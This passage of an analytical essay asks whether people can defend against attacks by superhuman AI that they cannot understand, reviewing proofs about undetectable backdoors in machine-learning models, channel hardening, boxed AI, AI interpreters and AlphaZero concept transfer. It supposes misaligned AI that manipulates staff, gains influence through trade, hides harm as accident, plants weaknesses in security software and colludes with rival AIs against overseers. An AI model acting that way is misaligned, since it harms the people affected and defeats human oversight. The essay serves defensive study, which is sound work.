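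Even a few bits of information can help a lot. Suppose the classes are equally large and the bank can slow down all the activity in any one of them. With no information, it has to slow down everything. With one bit, it has to slow down only half of its business, and with 10 bits, about a thousandth. Real classes vary in size, but the example shows why a rough description of an attack can be enough to act on.

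A short label can still be hard to find. In the case where the $400,000 vanished with no call and no recorded transfer, 10 bits might have been enough to name the answer, but the managers had no evidence for choosing one label over another. The right class might also have been missing from their list. The counting argument doesn't address either problem. If an explanation has to be exact and complete, the argument supports the first step of the pessimistic case, that the mechanism stays unexplained, but not the second, that defenders who don't know the mechanism can't name the class.

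### Flaws that no efficient test can find

Cryptographers have proved a limit on inspection that is harder to get around. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) describes a hypothetical bank that pays an outside company to train a model for approving loans. The company could plant a backdoor, a hidden flaw that lets anyone with a secret key get a loan approved by making tiny changes to the application, for example in the last digits of the amount. It could then sell applicants the use of this backdoor. The paper proves two theorems about whether the bank could detect it.

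The first theorem applies to any classifier, meaning any model that sorts inputs into categories. The company can plant a backdoor so that nobody who only submits applications and reads the answers can feasibly find even one case where the altered model and the original differ. The proof assumes that secure digital signatures exist, which much of internet security relies on. The second theorem covers a bank that can see everything, including the model's weights and training data. For two particular training methods, no efficient test can distinguish a model with a backdoor from one without. "Efficient" here means that the test's running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the size of the problem. This result assumes that certain mathematical problems are hard, one family of which also underlies modern encryption.

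*Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa, 2026) points out that the second theorem covers only networks with one hidden layer. It adds that for one of the two methods, an outsider without the key could manipulate the model more effectively than the backdoor's owner could, so the backdoor gave its owner no special power even though it was hard to detect.

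Bogdanov and colleagues extend the result to deep networks whose first layer is a fixed random matrix that compresses the input, whose later layers don't stretch or shrink differences by much, and whose inputs are whole numbers from a limited range. Even a tester with unlimited computing power could do little better than guess whether the trainer had planted a backdoor in such a network. If the first layer turns n numbers into m, the tester's advantage over guessing is at most roughly the square root of m/n, a limit that shrinks as the compression increases.

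The flaw lets its owner find, for any input, a very different one that the network treats as almost the same. Under standard cryptographic assumptions, nobody else can efficiently find a pair that even comes close to meeting this description. A tester with unlimited computing power could find such pairs by brute force, but honest networks of this type contain them too, so finding one would not prove tampering. The theorem doesn't cover large language models as they stand, because they don't start with a fixed random layer.

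These theorems are about inspecting a model before something goes wrong. Once the bad loans come to light, the bank knows that the model approved them and that no employee looked at them. It can then require an employee to check every large loan, whatever is hidden in the model. But the first of the 2022 theorems also limits what victims can learn after an attack. Even someone who can request doctored applications of their own choosing can't use them to make a new one, so the victims can collect many examples and still not have the key.

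The bank might instead try to catch each doctored application as it arrives. *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation* (Christiano, Hilton and colleagues, 2024) studies a defender who has the full model and must decide whether a given input sets off a backdoor. The paper proves that an efficient defence exists whenever an efficient algorithm could learn the model's class of functions from examples. It also proves, under cryptographic assumptions, that no efficient defence exists for circuits in general, a class broad enough to include almost any practical program. Both results require the attacker's method to work for a randomly chosen trigger, because attackers who chose their own could hide it too easily.

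Defending can also be easier than learning. Christiano and colleagues give the example of decision trees, models that reach an answer through a series of yes-or-no questions. If all inputs are equally likely, the defender can check an input in about the time it takes to run a tree once, which is faster than learning the tree.

### Removing a flaw without finding it

*Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) proves that for some tasks a defender can neutralize any backdoor in a model, including one that no test could detect. The defender only needs to query the model, not look inside it. The paper compares this to handwashing, which people do without knowing whether they have germs on their hands, because it removes any that are there and does no harm if there are none.

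The defender's options depend on the true pattern in the data, which the attacker doesn't control. If the correct answers come close to a linear or polynomial formula, the defender can get a clean answer for any single input, even one the attacker chose. If they come close to a function with a few strong components in a certain mathematical breakdown, the defender can produce a whole clean model. Such functions include short decision trees and rules that depend on only a few input variables.

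The theorems behind the defence assume that inputs are spread evenly over their range and that the suspect model is accurate on average. The defender can easily check the model's average accuracy on a random sample. In the basic method for linear formulas, the model's usual error has to be 20n times smaller than the error the defender will accept, where n is the number of inputs. With 100 inputs, that means 2,000 times smaller. But the defence doesn't need more questions as the number of inputs grows, whereas training a new model would need more examples.

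The main limit is that the defender has to know beforehand that the data follow one of these patterns. Goldwasser and colleagues show that no method can repair a model for every kind of data with fewer resources than training a new one, and they leave open whether other suitable patterns are common in real data. A bank whose loans follow no such pattern could still replace the model with one it trained itself, if it had the money and expertise. Either way, the bank needs to know about loans but not about the attack.

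*Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) proves another theorem, about learning from examples of an attack. Kaneko distinguishes blocking one trigger from recovering the rule that makes an input a trigger. Blocking a trigger stops only that trigger, and an attacker who has the rule can keep producing new ones. The theorem covers attackers who plant the rule solely through the labels on training examples. Because the model had to learn the rule from those examples, a defender who has full access to the model, knows the training method and holds as many labelled examples can repeat the training and learn the rule too. The attacker can't prevent this by choosing a rule that is too hard to learn, because then the model would not have learned it either.

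Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. When the rule depended on one secret position in the input, the attacker's success and the defender's ability to reconstruct the rule rose together. Both stayed at chance when the rule was built on a hard cryptographic problem.

The theorem doesn't apply to attackers who write a flaw directly into a model's weights or tamper with the random numbers used in training, as in the second theorem of 2022. It also assumes that the defender has representative examples of triggers. Kaneko notes that in practice these come from staged attacks by friendly testers or from analysis after an incident, and that an attacker can make them scarce. An attacker who uses a backdoor only once leaves the defender a single example.

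## The reply that every attack needs a channel defenders can study

A defender with only one example of an attack, or none, can still study the channels that attacks have to use. Whatever an attacker wants to steal, break or kill has a physical location, and the attacker is usually somewhere else, so something has to travel between them, such as a signal, a parcel, a germ or an instruction that a person obeys. If defenders can list every channel to what they want to protect, and harden each one, they will stop some attacks that nobody has imagined.

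This answers the last step of the pessimistic argument, that defenders who can't name the class of an attack can't harden the right channel. If they harden every channel, they don't have to pick the right one. They can also do this before the first attack, so they don't have to survive one to learn from it. But they need a complete list of channels, and they have to be able to tolerate the hardened channels afterwards.

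### Defences downstream of the AI

In *AI as Normal Technology*, a 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that the main defences against misuse of AI belong downstream of the AI, where an attack would land. Their example is phishing emails, which trick employees into giving up their passwords. An AI asked to write a persuasive email can't tell whether it is for marketing or for fraud, so training the AI to refuse does little good. Email filters, browsers that block malicious websites and operating systems that prevent unauthorized access were developed over decades against human attackers, and they don't depend on who or what wrote the email. Narayanan and Kapoor expect the same kind of defence to work against a misaligned AI, together with the controls that institutions already place on important decisions.

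The journalist Derek Thompson admired the essay but doubted its conclusion. In *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate* (2026), he asks what happens if AI starts to improve itself, which cars and electricity never did. Kapoor and Narayanan answered him in a second essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, with examples of new kinds of attack that people had adapted to. The internet enabled worms, programs that copy themselves from one computer to the next, and they did billions of dollars of damage. Defenders responded by paying people to report flaws, building safer browsers and operating systems, testing software automatically and patching it better, rather than by restricting access to the internet.

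Another of their examples is free programs, which for years have found software flaws on a scale no person can match. Fuzzers, for instance, feed a program huge numbers of odd inputs to see which ones make it crash. Attackers could use these tools too, but defenders gained more because they had deeper access to their own systems. The example is encouraging, though a fuzzer's results are easy to understand, because an engineer can rerun the input that crashed the program and watch what happens. People have coped with a tool that searches far better than they do, but an opponent whose finished attack they can't follow is harder to cope with.

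Kapoor and Narayanan point out that a biological attacker needs materials, specialized equipment and practical skills that are hard to put into words, as well as information. Suppliers can screen orders, governments can track dangerous materials, and trusted experts can look for gaps in these defenses by trying to make dangerous compounds with AI help. These measures help whether or not the attacker uses AI.

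Narayanan and Kapoor don't offer these defences as a way to beat a superintelligence, a concept they think is incoherent as usually described. They also doubt that AI will be much more capable than people assisted by AI. They admit that some measures they favour, such as making powerful models widely available, could make a superintelligence harder to control if one appeared. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (2024) extends a similar approach to harms from loss of control. It defines adaptation as reducing the expected harm from advanced AI at a given level of capability and spread. This describes the defender's task well, but it doesn't show that the task is possible against a superintelligence, because that depends on the channels through which it attacks.

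### What known physics rules out

An attack that used an undiscovered force would bypass every channel anyone has listed. Carroll (2021), in *The Quantum Field Theory on Which the Everyday World Supervenes*, gives reasons to think that no such force could matter in everyday life. He argues that physicists already have a complete account, at the level of particles and forces, of what underlies biology, chemistry and technology. They haven't explained everything, including dark matter, but any undiscovered particle must be too heavy, too rare or too weakly connected to ordinary matter to affect it noticeably. Part of his argument is that quantum theory links the ways particles can interact. Roughly, if a new particle could push ordinary particles around, then collisions between ordinary particles would create it, and physicists would have seen it in experiments.

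Carroll calls this a good reason to believe the claim rather than a proof, because the basic principles of the theory could turn out to be wrong. If he is right, a superintelligence would have to hurt people with the same atoms, light and electricity that human attackers use. But he adds that understanding particles doesn't help much with understanding psychology or economics. A bank can be sure that whatever persuaded its clerk reached her as sound or light, but knowing this does almost nothing to help the bank protect her.

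The lists of channels that are most certain to be complete are the least useful to defenders. Every attack travels through matter or energy, but nobody can harden matter and energy in general. Defenders can act on a list that names phone lines, payment orders and laboratory deliveries, though the more specific they make it, the more likely they are to leave out a channel.

### The experiments a new weapon would need

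Physics also affects how fast an attacker could build something unfamiliar. Yudkowsky's example of a tiny factory made from mail-order proteins assumes that an AI could design machinery that works almost the first time. Knowing the laws of physics isn't enough for that, because many exact calculations are too large for any computer. One sodium-chlorine pair in table salt has 28 electrons. Describing their joint quantum state on a grid with only ten points in each direction would take 10⁸⁴ numbers, more than there are atoms in the observable universe.

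Physicists use approximations instead, and these are slow or inaccurate. In one of the most accurate practical methods, the work grows with the fourth power of the number of electrons. If a machine takes 100 minutes to handle 100 electrons, it needs about two years to handle 1,000. Even then, in results from 2006, the method's prediction of an electrical property of diamond was off by about 8%. A designer who can't calculate how a material will behave has to make some and measure it.

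Experiments can also fail for reasons that no theorist thought of. In the early 2000s, the Nanofactory Collaboration planned to build machines out of diamond by placing carbon atoms with a microscopic tool. Its theorists published about a dozen papers of calculations. Philip Moriarty's team at the University of Nottingham then tried to work with real diamond. After ten months they had only a few poor images of its surface, partly because the microscope's tip was so difficult to repair after it touched such a hard material. They switched to silicon and had more success.

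An AI that needed experiments would have to rent a laboratory, order parts, and hire people or build robots to do the work. Each step goes through a channel that defenders can watch, and each failed batch means more orders and more time. A plan that might take days by calculation alone could take years, and someone might question the laboratory's purpose during that time.

This argument is much weaker against attackers who don't need anything new. Botulinum toxin already kills in tiny doses, and biologists already know how to modify viruses. Approximations can also improve suddenly. AlphaFold, an AI system from Google DeepMind, predicted the shapes of proteins far better than earlier methods, without solving the underlying quantum equations. A million AI researchers with a cooperative government could run many more experiments than one university group, and they wouldn't need to hide, because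 deliveries to a respected national laboratory don't look suspicious.

### A calculation with a missing channel

A small calculation shows how much depends on the completeness of the list. All the numbers in it are illustrative. Suppose an attack has to cross three channels, each of which independently stops 90% of attempts. The attack then succeeds with probability

0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.001, or 0.1%.

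Now suppose there is a 5% chance that the defenders left a route off their list, and that an attack by this route always works. The probability of success becomes

0.95 × 0.001 + 0.05 × 1 = 0.05095, or about 5.1%.

About 98% of the remaining risk comes from the chance that the defenders' list is missing a route. If they add a fourth barrier as good as the other three, the total risk falls only to about 5.0%. If they instead halve the chance of a missing route, it falls to about 2.6%.

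*Probing the Improbable* (Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg, 2008) uses the same formula for the risk of rare disasters. In its example, a report puts the chance of a catastrophe at one in a billion. If there is a one in a thousand chance that the report's argument is flawed, and a one in a thousand chance of catastrophe if the argument is flawed, the real risk is just over one in a million. That is about a thousand times the report's figure, and nearly all of it comes from the possible flaw.

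Ord and colleagues suggest reducing this kind of risk with a second, independent argument. Two teams could list the channels separately. If each had a 5% chance of missing the route and their mistakes were independent, both would miss it 0.25% of the time, and the attacker's chance of success would fall to about 0.35%. Real teams would do worse, because people with the same training tend to overlook the same things.

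The calculation overstates the attacker's chances in one way, since a route that defenders have overlooked won't always work, but it understates them in two others. First, if one stolen password opens all three channels, the three barriers work no better than one, and the attack succeeds 10% of the time even if the list is complete. Second, an attacker who can try a thousand times, with a 0.1% chance each time, has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. Defenders would have many failed attempts to study, provided they noticed them.

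### Attackers who step outside the list

In computer security, attackers often succeed by doing something the defenders' model left out. In *AI safety mindset*, Yudkowsky compares building bridges with building secure systems. A bridge builder needs one design that stands up, while a security engineer needs a design that defeats every attack the opponent can think of. Even if every attack so far has failed, that doesn't prove the next one will.

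The same objection applies to arguments that a calculation is too difficult. Suppose an AI has to guess a ten-character password that an employee chose. With only lower-case letters and digits, there are more than a million billion possibilities, and chatting with the employee for a week won't narrow them down enough. But the AI could ignore the password and look for a bug in the program that checks it. Similarly, showing that a diamond nanofactory is impractical rules out one plan but leaves the attacker free to look for others. Researchers have found overlooked routes even in ordinary processors, which can leak secrets through side channels such as the time a calculation takes.

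This objection is serious, but people can take it too far. When someone shows that a proposed attack is impossible, a pessimist can always answer that a superintelligence would think of a different one. That may be true, but it isn't evidence that a workable attack exists. After many proposed attacks prove impractical, defenders have some reason to worry less, though not as much as if they could check every possible plan.

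Defenders can also close gaps without working out how anyone would use them. Some companies used to send emails from made-up addresses at donotreply.com, a domain they didn't own, because they assumed that any replies would disappear. Someone registered the domain and received the replies, which included returned copies of messages containing bank statements and information about military bases in Iraq. The computer scientist Ed Felten, whom Yudkowsky quotes, points out that the companies could have avoided this either by thinking hard about what might be sent to the address or by deciding not to use a domain they didn't control, even though using it seemed harmless. The second way doesn't require them to be cleverer than the attacker. The developers of OpenBSD, an operating system designed for security, similarly treat every bug that causes a crash as a security flaw.

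Extra safeguards can also weaken security. The designers of Enigma, the German cipher machine, added a part that sent each letter back through the wheels to scramble it again. As a side effect, the machine could never encode a letter as itself, which helped codebreakers. Similarly, a bank that collects more personal information to check callers' identities gives thieves something new to steal.

It often helps to start the list from the thing that needs protection. A bank can list nearly all the ways money leaves it, even though it can't list all the ways to deceive a clerk, because the money almost always leaves through a change to the ledger or with somebody carrying cash out of the building. A city has no such bottleneck, because its people breathe, eat, travel, take medicine and believe what they hear, and harm can reach them through any of these.

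### Channels too useful to close

Some channels are well known but too valuable to close. *Boxed AI*, an entry in an online reference work on AI alignment, describes this problem for an AI that can only talk to its operators. The operators need a channel that carries information important enough to change the world but that the AI can't use to manipulate them. They could probably let the AI report safely whether certain theorems have proofs, if people chose the theorems beforehand and a simple program checked each proof. But nobody knows how to save the world with such information. Advice about medicine or policy would be far more useful, but it would also give the AI far more opportunity to influence its readers.

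Trade causes a similar problem, because people don't usually defend themselves against things they want. *AGI Analogies*, an essay on how people imagine advanced AI, gives the example of cows, which humans feed, shelter and protect because beef tastes good. The analogy is limited, since cows didn't plan this and most of them end up as food. But an AI that sold useful services could acquire money, computers and influence through deals that pleased everyone involved, and defences against force and fraud wouldn't stop it.

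Defenders can leave such channels open and limit what passes through them. Narayanan and Kapoor recommend the principle of least privilege, which gives each person or program only the access it needs. They also recommend making actions reversible and using circuit breakers, which stop a system automatically when it crosses a safety threshold. Stock exchanges added new circuit breakers after the Flash Crash of 2010, in which automated trading probably played a part. Under such rules, an employee could talk freely with an AI without being able to do anything disastrous as a result.

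Such limits have drawbacks. Narayanan and Kapoor warn that if a person has to approve everything an AI does, the person usually ends up approving without looking, or the company loses business to a less careful competitor. They would require human approval only for decisions that need it. Defenders would then have to know which decisions those are, and a patient attacker could cause a large effect through many decisions that each seemed too small to check.

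### Two signatures, a delay and a screened order

Three existing safeguards show how well limits of this kind work against persuasion. One is the two-person rule, which requires two people to agree before a bank makes a large payment or a crew launches a nuclear missile. The second person still has to agree, whether the attacker won over the first with a cloned voice, a bribe or a method psychologists have never seen.

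The rule is much weaker if the attacker can approach many people. Suppose, again with illustrative numbers, that a caller can persuade one clerk in ten. If two clerks decide independently, the caller gets past both one time in a hundred. A caller who tries 500 branches has a better than 99% chance of succeeding at least once. The clerks also may not decide independently. If both hear the same convincing story, or the second trusts the first, the second signature may add little protection. The second clerk is more useful if she has her own source of information, such as a call-back to the customer.

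A bank can delay a first payment to a new recipient to give the real customer time to object. The delay helps less if the attacker has persuaded the customer too, because the customer might reconsider only if the persuasion wears off before the payment goes through. If an attacker persuades many customers at once, each of them may just wait. The bank can still notice hundreds of unusual payments in the queue and stop them all, unless the attacker has also persuaded the managers.

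The third safeguard is screening DNA orders. A company that makes DNA can compare each order with the sequences of known pathogens and toxins, and check who the customer is. This works even if the customer sincerely believes the order is for a vaccine, because the company looks at the sequence as well as the person. But the comparison won't catch a sequence that an AI has just invented unless it resembles a known one. An attacker could also persuade many people to order short, harmless-looking pieces from different companies, and someone else to assemble the pieces. The companies would have to share their records to catch this. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) includes DNA screening among measures that could make society more resilient to AI, and describes current efforts of this kind as uneven and largely untested.

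People also write the rules and can change them. If a payment system refuses all transfers above a limit, an attacker can still persuade the manager who sets the limit to raise it. A government that came to trust an AI could repeal the law on DNA screening in the ordinary way. Safeguards like these work best when an attacker can persuade only a few people.

The number of people an AI could persuade therefore matters. Narayanan and Kapoor predict that AI won't do meaningfully better than trained humans at persuading people to act against their own interests. They point out that people in AI persuasion experiments usually have little at stake, since they are asked only to change an opinion or give up a small sum. The same limitation applies to a 2025 experiment in which GPT-4, given personal details about its opponents, was more persuasive than humans in most debates. But the clerk who sends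 $400,000 to a fraudster doesn't think she is acting against her own interests, so an attacker may only need to mislead people about what their interests are.

### Hardening that comes too late

Defenders may know which channel to harden and still not do it in time. Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledge that attackers had a large advantage in the early years of internet attacks, when 15-year-olds brought down leading shopping sites and search engines. They expect AI to cause similar trouble for schools, hospitals, power grids and small government agencies, which often have weak defences.

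Narayanan and Kapoor's view of technology makes this problem look worse. They expect AI to change the economy slowly, because organizations take years or decades to adopt new tools, especially where safety is important. The same delays would slow new defences. A hospital that needs ten years to start using AI for diagnosis might need just as long to replace its insecure computers. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves point out that attackers don't have to wait. They therefore think governments should invest in resilience now, but say the US government has done little so far and is poor at the coordination this requires.

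Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, gives a more hopeful example in *My response to AI 2027* (2025). In the scenario he was responding to, an AI kills most people with a biological weapon that spreads quietly before it takes effect. Buterin estimates that better air in buildings could cut the spread of an airborne disease by a factor of 4, immediate warnings telling infected people to isolate by a factor of 3, and simple ways of strengthening the immune system by a factor of 1.5. Together, these could cut the spread by a factor of 18. He gives a range of 10 to 20 and concludes that even measles would stop spreading.

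That conclusion depends on where the true figure falls in the range. In a population without immunity, each person with measles infects about 12 to 18 others. Dividing that number by 18 brings it to one or fewer, so an outbreak would stop growing. Dividing it by 10 leaves 1.2 to 1.8, and the disease would keep spreading. An engineered disease could also be more infectious than measles. Still, these measures would slow any airborne disease, whoever made it and however it worked, and they would save lives even without an attack. Buterin adds that constant genetic sequencing of viruses in the environment would make it hard for a disease to spread unnoticed.

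Somebody would first have to put air filters and sensors in most of the world's buildings, which might take decades at today's pace. But if AI can build factories across the countryside within a few years, as it does in the scenario, it could install filters quickly too. The defenders would need AI that they could trust and that was almost as capable as the attacker's.

### Attacks that look like accidents

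Defenders may not study a channel if they don't know that anyone has attacked them. A fire at a power station or a cluster of illnesses might have an innocent explanation, and a careful attacker would make sure that such an explanation seemed plausible.

Many defenses against attacks work just as well against accidents, so defenders often don't need to know which one they face. Fire doors stop both accidental fires and arson. In 1988, Britain banned feeding the remains of cattle and sheep to cattle before scientists agreed on what caused mad cow disease, and the ban would have made equal sense if someone had spread the disease on purpose. Accident investigators also look for the point where a safeguard failed, as they would after an attack.

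This works best when harm comes in distinct events. Narayanan and Kapoor contrast transport with social media. After a crash, investigators can usually trace the harm to a particular vehicle or part. People blame social media for many social problems, but researchers still disagree about how much of the harm it causes, because the effects are gradual and have many other possible causes. An attack that caused harm like this could go on for years while experts argued about whether anything was wrong.

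An attacker who hides harm within chance variation has to keep it small, at least for a time. Suppose a town normally has about 100 cases of some illness each year. Chance alone makes the number vary by about 10, so no one would notice an attacker who added five. If the attacker did the same in 20 towns, health officials who pooled the records would see 100 extra cases on top of 2,000. The total would vary by chance by only about 45, and an excess of 100 would happen by luck about one year in eighty, which would be a reason to investigate, though not proof of an attack.

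Pooling helps only if the attack does visible harm before it is too late. An AI that spends ten years making friends, earning money and placing its software in power stations may not harm anyone in that time. It would leave records of purchases and access, but a successful company would leave similar ones.

### Asking another AI to explain the attack

Defenders might also use their own AI systems to interpret attacks that people can't understand. Narayanan and Kapoor think AI often helps defenders more than attackers, since defenders can search their own systems for flaws and fix them first. They also note that defenders can examine the inside of a suspect AI, and mention designs in which a simpler, more reliable AI supervises a more capable one. Interpreting an attack would be easier than inventing one, because the defenders' AI would only need to work out which channel the attack used.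 People could then harden that channel.

People who rely on such an interpreter have to assume it is capable enough to follow the attack and honest enough to tell them what it finds. These assumptions can conflict, because the most capable AI available may be the one they have most reason to distrust. A commenter in *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027* argues that the world's most powerful AIs must be aligned at any given time, though it may be acceptable if weaker ones are not. If that is right, defenders are back to having to solve the alignment problem. And if the same untrustworthy AIs also designed the filters and wrote the security software, they could leave weaknesses for an attacker to use.

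Several AIs from different developers could check one another. Yudkowsky doubts this would work for long with superintelligences, which might find ways to cooperate against the people who set them up as rivals. He bases this partly on formal work on the Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which each of two players does better by betraying the other, whatever the other does, but both do better if they both cooperate than if they both betray. In some versions, the players are computer programs that can read each other's code, and researchers have proved that such programs can reliably cooperate even if they play only once. But AIs from different developers might not be able to read each other's code, and they might not have the same goals. Keeping them from communicating would make cooperation harder. Several copies of one model would help little, because they would probably share any blind spot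 or hidden goal.

People can test an AI's explanation of a past attack as they would any other, by blocking the step the AI identifies as the cause and seeing whether the attack still works, though the AI might still have left something out. This is easiest for attacks on computers, because engineers can repeat an intrusion on a copy of the network. They can also sometimes neutralize a flaw without an explanation. A persuasive phone call is much harder to test, because investigators can't return the clerk who answered to her earlier state of mind and play her a different call.

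## Tests of whether people can understand superhuman performance

Chess is a good way to test how much people can learn from an opponent that nearly always beats them. Computers have played it better than any human since the 1990s, and investigators can replay a game as often as they like, unlike a phone call to a clerk who has already heard it. AI systems have since done surprising things in other fields, such as identifying where someone took a photograph and changing people's political views. People can examine these results too and try to work out how the systems produced them.

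### Teaching AlphaZero's ideas to grandmasters

Google DeepMind's AlphaZero program learned chess by playing against itself, without studying human games. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) looked for ideas that AlphaZero used but people didn't, then tried to teach them to four grandmasters, all current or former world champions.

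Inside AlphaZero's neural network, each chess position becomes a long list of numbers. The researchers treated an idea, or "concept", as a list of weights that turns those numbers into a single score. To find one, they compared the line of play that AlphaZero preferred in some position with a worse line that it had also examined. Write z⁺ for the numbers at one point along the preferred line, and z⁻ for the numbers at the same point along the worse line. The researchers looked for weights v such that

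v · z⁺ ≥ v · z⁻

at every step, where the dot means multiplying the matching entries and adding up the results. Many sets of weights meet this condition, so they took the one whose entries had the smallest total size, which usually leaves most of the weights at zero. If the same weights also separate good lines from bad ones in other positions, they probably capture something that AlphaZero uses regularly, even if nobody can say what it is.

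Some evidence suggested that AlphaZero had ideas that were new to humans. The researchers ran 17,184 positions from its games and the same number from grandmasters' games through the network. In one late layer, the network's activations varied in 8,269 independent directions for AlphaZero's positions and 7,857 for the grandmasters'. The difference of about 5% is a rough sign that AlphaZero's games contain patterns that human games don't.

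The search produced far more candidates than anyone could teach, so the researchers filtered them. They trained an early, weaker version of AlphaZero on examples of each concept and checked whether it then chose the same moves as the full version in new examples. This teachability test removed 97.6% of the concepts. They also dropped any concept they could build as easily from patterns in human games as from patterns in AlphaZero's games, which removed 27.1% of the rest. About 17 of every 1,000 candidates passed both filters.

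Each grandmaster worked on three or four of the surviving concepts. They first tried four puzzles per concept without help, then studied the same puzzles with AlphaZero's solutions, and finally tried new puzzles on the same concepts. Nobody told them what the concepts were. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

| Grandmaster | Solved before | Solved after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
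| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

Together they went from solving 13 of 52 puzzles (25%) to solving 24 of 51 (47%). Scores rose on eight of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on three and fell on two. The average gain was 0.85 puzzles per concept. The paper reports a standard error of 0.12 for this average, but the published counts imply at least 0.3. The result is therefore less certain than reported, though it still points to a real improvement.

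It is less clear why the grandmasters improved. Seeing AlphaZero's solutions may simply have taught them to look for strange moves. Schut and colleagues raise this possibility, but think it less likely with players who look for unusual ideas all the time. A comparison with grandmasters who studied unrelated AlphaZero positions would have helped to settle the question. The researchers did make that comparison with the weaker version of AlphaZero, which learned much less from random positions than from examples of the concept.

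One of the puzzles illustrates what the grandmasters were learning. A grandmaster developed a bishop to a sensible square near the centre. AlphaZero, playing White, first put the bishop somewhere else, where a black pawn could chase it away, and then retreated it to the square the grandmaster had chosen. The detour took an extra move, but the pawn's advance weakened the defences around Black's king. A few moves later, AlphaZero could give up its queen for a knight and a bishop, which by the usual count is nine points of material for six. White stands better after this sacrifice if the pawn has moved, but is lost if it hasn't.

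People can follow this once they see the moves played out. Schut and colleagues found it harder to say what this puzzle had in common with others on the same concept, and they warn that their descriptions may miss some of its depth. Still, one grandmaster solved none of four puzzles before studying the concept and two of four afterward. People can apparently learn to recognize a kind of position from examples before anyone can describe it in words. That would help an experienced fraud investigator, but a bank needs a written rule if it wants all its clerks to follow it.

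### What the filter left out

Because of the teachability filter, the study can't show that people could learn all of AlphaZero's concepts. The grandmasters saw only concepts that a weaker version of AlphaZero had already learned from examples, so they weren't tested on any that were too intricate for that version.

The filter discarded 97.6% of the candidate ideas from AlphaZero, but some of these, perhaps many, were ideas that players already knew or patterns that fitted only a single position. The figure therefore doesn't measure how many of AlphaZero's ideas are beyond people. The method could also miss ideas that don't correspond to a simple set of weights.

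The grandmasters had several advantages that the victims of an attack would lack. They rank in the top 0.004% of internationally rated players. The researchers could also look inside AlphaZero, pick clear examples and supply the right answers, and they gave the grandmasters four worked examples of each technique. But investigators may be better off in one respect, because the grandmasters had little time and couldn't try their own moves against AlphaZero to see how it would exploit their mistakes. Schut and colleagues suggest allowing this as an improvement. Engineers with a copy of a network can do something similar with an intrusion.

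### Human ideas inside the machine

McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2022), in *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*, found many strong matches between human chess concepts and the patterns that formed inside AlphaZero's network during training, although it had never seen a human game. The matches probably arose because AlphaZero and human players face the same board and rules. An AI that attacked a bank would likewise have to deal with the ledgers and payment systems that the bank's staff know, so some of its ideas would probably be familiar to them.

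Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues, in *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, found a less reassuring pattern in a different program, which plays at grandmaster level without searching ahead. They tried to tell from the numbers in each of several layers whether a position had a feature that human players care about, such as control of the centre or a knight on a secure advanced square. Their accuracy was up to 85% in the early layers, but typically between 50% and 65% by layer 15 of 18, where guessing would get about 50%. They conclude that the representations useful for winning games diverge from the ones that match human thinking.

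Another possible explanation, and a more ordinary one, is that the last layers only have to produce a move, so they may drop information that earlier layers have already used. The tests could also miss a feature that the later layers hold in a more complicated form. And since the program isn't superhuman, the study can't show what these layers would look like in one that is.

The same program also had trouble with unfamiliar positions. It plays closer to amateur level in Chess960, a version of chess that shuffles the starting places of the pieces. The researchers' best method for detecting secure knights fell from about 84% accuracy to 72% when they trained it on ordinary chess and tested it on Chess960. So a machine can be hard to understand and still depend heavily on familiar situations. People have also found exploitable blind spots in superhuman Go programs.

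### Perfect play without reasons

When only a few pieces are left on a chessboard, a computer can work out the correct result of every possible position. It starts with all the positions in which Black is checkmated. It then finds every position in which White can give checkmate in one move, then every position in which Black can't avoid reaching one of those, and keeps working backwards until there are no more to add. The finished database contains the fastest win from every winning position, but no strategy or reasons. These databases now cover every position with seven pieces or fewer, counting the kings.

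Some of these databases have overturned expert opinion. Players thought that two bishops could not generally beat a single knight, until a database showed that the bishops win from more than 90% of positions. Players also thought that a rook and bishop against two knights was usually a draw, but in 1991 Lewis Stiller extended the method to six pieces and found that the rook and bishop win about 95% of the time. One of those wins takes 223 moves to reach the first important capture. For most of those moves, the pieces move around the board with no visible plan, and a grandmaster understands them little better than a beginner does.

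This is a problem for the idea that people can understand anything they can experiment on. A player can move one piece to the next square and check in the database whether White still wins. The answer is instant and always right, and the player can check as many positions as they like. Few investigators will ever be able to test single changes this easily and reliably, yet nobody has turned the longest wins into a plan that a person could follow.

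Players have still learned useful things from the databases. Someone with a knight now knows to avoid exchanges that would leave the knight alone against two bishops. They can follow this rule without knowing how the bishops win, much as a clerk can call a customer back without knowing how voice cloning works. The rule is practical because the player can see the exchange coming and can usually make another move. It wouldn't help a player already in the losing ending.

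Some of the endings could also be explained. Between 1992 and 1995 the grandmaster John Nunn published three books that analysed more than 20 of them, and he expected people to keep finding simpler explanations. Whether people can learn from perfect play therefore seems to depend a good deal on the ending. With enough work, an expert can find patterns in some endings, but the longest may have no explanation much shorter than the list of moves.

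### Where someone took a photograph

Yudkowsky's chimpanzee can't understand an air conditioner. The blogger Scott Alexander similarly describes a chimpanzee that feels safe in a tree because it can't imagine a helicopter. In Astral Codex Ten's *Testing AI's GeoGuessr Genius*, he writes that o3, an OpenAI model from 2025, made him feel like that chimpanzee. The journalist Kelsey Piper had shown o3 a picture of an ordinary-looking beach, and it correctly named the beach, in Monterey, California.

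Alexander tested o3 on five pictures. One came from Google Street View and the others were old photographs of his own that he had never put online. He removed the hidden data from the files and flipped the images to make cheating harder.

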